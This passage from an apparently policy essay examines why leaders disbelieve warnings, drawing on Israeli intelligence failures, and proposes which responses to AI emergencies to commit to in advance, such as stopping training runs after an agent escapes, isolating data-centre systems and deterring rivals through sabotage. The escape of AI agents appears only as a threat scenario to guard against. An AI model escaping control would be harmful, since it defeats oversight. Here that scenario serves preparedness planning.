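Langan Riekhof and Lin suggest several ways to reduce leaders' disbelief, or at least make it less harmful. The case for bypassing leaders assumes this disbelief can't be changed.

The simplest measure is regular contact between officials and researchers, along with a trusted team of experts ready to assess a surprise quickly. Nimitz believed his codebreakers' forecast partly because he knew the officers and had questioned them about their methods. An official with similar contacts in AI could get a second opinion on a company's alarming test result within a day. But if most of those contacts work for the leading AI companies, the official may just pick up the companies' assumptions.

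#### Israel's devil's advocates

Israel's military intelligence had a devil's-advocate unit for almost fifty years before the Hamas attack. The unit dates from 1974, according to Al Majalla.

The unit's head did warn four times in the three weeks before the 2023 attack that Hamas might soon start a confrontation, according to a television report cited in The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. Two of these warnings, in late September, went to all the senior decision-makers in the army and the government.

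Betts argued that colleagues may discount a devil's advocate because disagreeing is the advocate's job. That may have happened here, but it would help to know how often the unit had sent similar warnings when no attack followed. As the newspaper describes them, the warnings were also fairly general, and Dahl found that general warnings rarely persuade anyone to act. According to The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later Lessons from Israel’s October 7 Intelligence Failures*, Israeli intelligence staff had also passed around single tactical reports without context, which were not persuasive on their own. A former head of the devil's advocate unit says strategic warning must draw on all available sources instead of selected raw reports.

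Israelis had not forgotten 1973 either. The fiftieth anniversary of the war fell just before Hamas attacked, and the press ran many articles about the old "conception". Bar (2024) reports in *7 October* that two weeks before the attack, the commander of Unit 8200 wrote to the unit that the same error could happen again and asked for more vigilance. The military still treated Hamas's plan as a distant ambition. People can know that fixed assumptions are dangerous without realising which of their own assumptions is wrong.

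Langan Riekhof and Lin propose a devil's advocate for policymakers rather than analysts. This person would make leaders consider seemingly unlikely events and prepare for them, at least by drawing up a contingency plan. The idea is promising because a leader can approve a plan without agreeing that the danger is coming. The plan would also make a later warning easier to accept, since the leader would already have a response to start from. The risk is that leaders approve the plan to satisfy the devil's advocate and never look at it again.

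#### Rehearsals and reviews

Rehearsals can show whether a plan works. Coyne and colleagues want Australia's national security exercises to combine several crises at once, such as a cyberattack and economic pressure from another country, and to measure how long agencies take to decide. They also want the cabinet to agree beforehand when officials may act on their own authority, and officials to practise doing so. Progress would mean fewer cases of escalating too slowly or too hastily. Measuring both is sensible, because an exercise that rewarded only speed would teach officials to respond to every false alarm.

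Langan Riekhof and Lin want reviews after a surprise to set out the harm caused by inaction, so that policymakers have more reason to prepare. In the earlier example, a leader who expected blame for only half the harm from an attack had a reason to wait too long. A review that blamed the leader for all of the harm would remove that reason. But the review has to cover political decisions, which the Israeli military's inquiries into October 2023 did not.

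Making leaders more receptive to warnings does not always help. If leaders in the invented example acted on 60% of alarms instead of 30%, the yearly total would fall from 3.9 to 2.9 when a response costs 2, but rise from 5.9 to 6.7 when it costs 30. If they acted on 60% of true alarms but only 15% of false ones, the total with the expensive response would be about 4.2, which is lower than if they never responded. Leaders therefore need help telling good warnings from bad ones, and just urging them to take warnings seriously could do harm. Contact with independent researchers and better evidence both seem more likely to help.

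### Which AI responses to commit to now

The responses best suited to advance commitment do little harm if the alarm is false and are easy to reverse. The table sorts some possible responses by these two criteria.

| Response | Suitable arrangement |
|---|---|
| Limiting what AI agents can reach and how fast they can act | Permanent |
| Keeping manual fallbacks for power, water and emergency communications | Permanent |
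| Stopping a training run when an agent escapes | Automatic trigger |
| Notifying victims and the government of an escape within a fixed time | Automatic trigger |
| Delaying the release of a model that crosses a danger threshold | Default, which leaders can cancel if they publish their reasons |
| Shutting down a whole data centre | Officials decide, under authority settled in advance |
| Slowing AI development across a country | Leaders decide |
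| Sabotaging a rival's AI programme | Leaders decide, if they consider it at all |

Companies and governments could adopt the permanent measures and automatic triggers now. A company can restart a training run it stopped by mistake, and an unnecessary notification wastes a few hours. But restricted agents are less useful, and requiring companies to report every minor fault could make the serious reports harder to notice.

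A developer loses more by delaying a release when competitors are only a few months behind. If delay were the default, outside testers would have time to check the result, and leaders could still cancel the delay if the threshold turned out to be badly chosen.

Data centres show how engineering can affect whether an automatic response makes sense. Jackson points out that emergency services may have clear authority to cut the power to a burning building but not to one that houses a harmful AI agent. Without preparation, they may also be unable to tell what to switch off. Shutting down a whole data centre over a false alarm would be expensive because it would disrupt every customer's work. If the operator could isolate one customer's system, a mistake would do far less damage, and an automatic response might make sense.

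A national slowdown would involve too great a loss to trigger automatically on present evidence. In the earlier example, a country that slowed down lost 50 if a rival carried on, which is too much to justify an automatic trigger even with false alarms cut to 5%. If the rival slowed down too, the loss would fall to 30, and a trigger would be worthwhile at the 5% false-alarm rate but not at the original one. Two countries that wanted to commit to slowing down together would therefore need good intelligence about the danger as well as an agreement. They would also need intelligence to check each other's compliance.

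Sabotage is the response least suited to a trigger set in advance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which a state that made an aggressive bid to dominate AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project. There is a reasonable argument for committing to this threat, because a rival is more likely to be deterred if it is sure sabotage will follow. But Mazarr objects that there is no obvious threshold at which to attack, and that intelligence about a rival's progress would probably not be reliable enough to justify starting a war. He also fears that each side would watch the other with near-paranoia.

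Mazarr expects AI far beyond human ability to arrive gradually and unevenly, which would make a threshold even harder to define. If he is wrong and it arrives suddenly, it might be easier to recognise, but there would be less time to check the evidence. In either case, a mistaken attack could start a war between nuclear powers, and no plausible reduction in false alarms would justify taking that risk by attacking automatically when a threshold is crossed.
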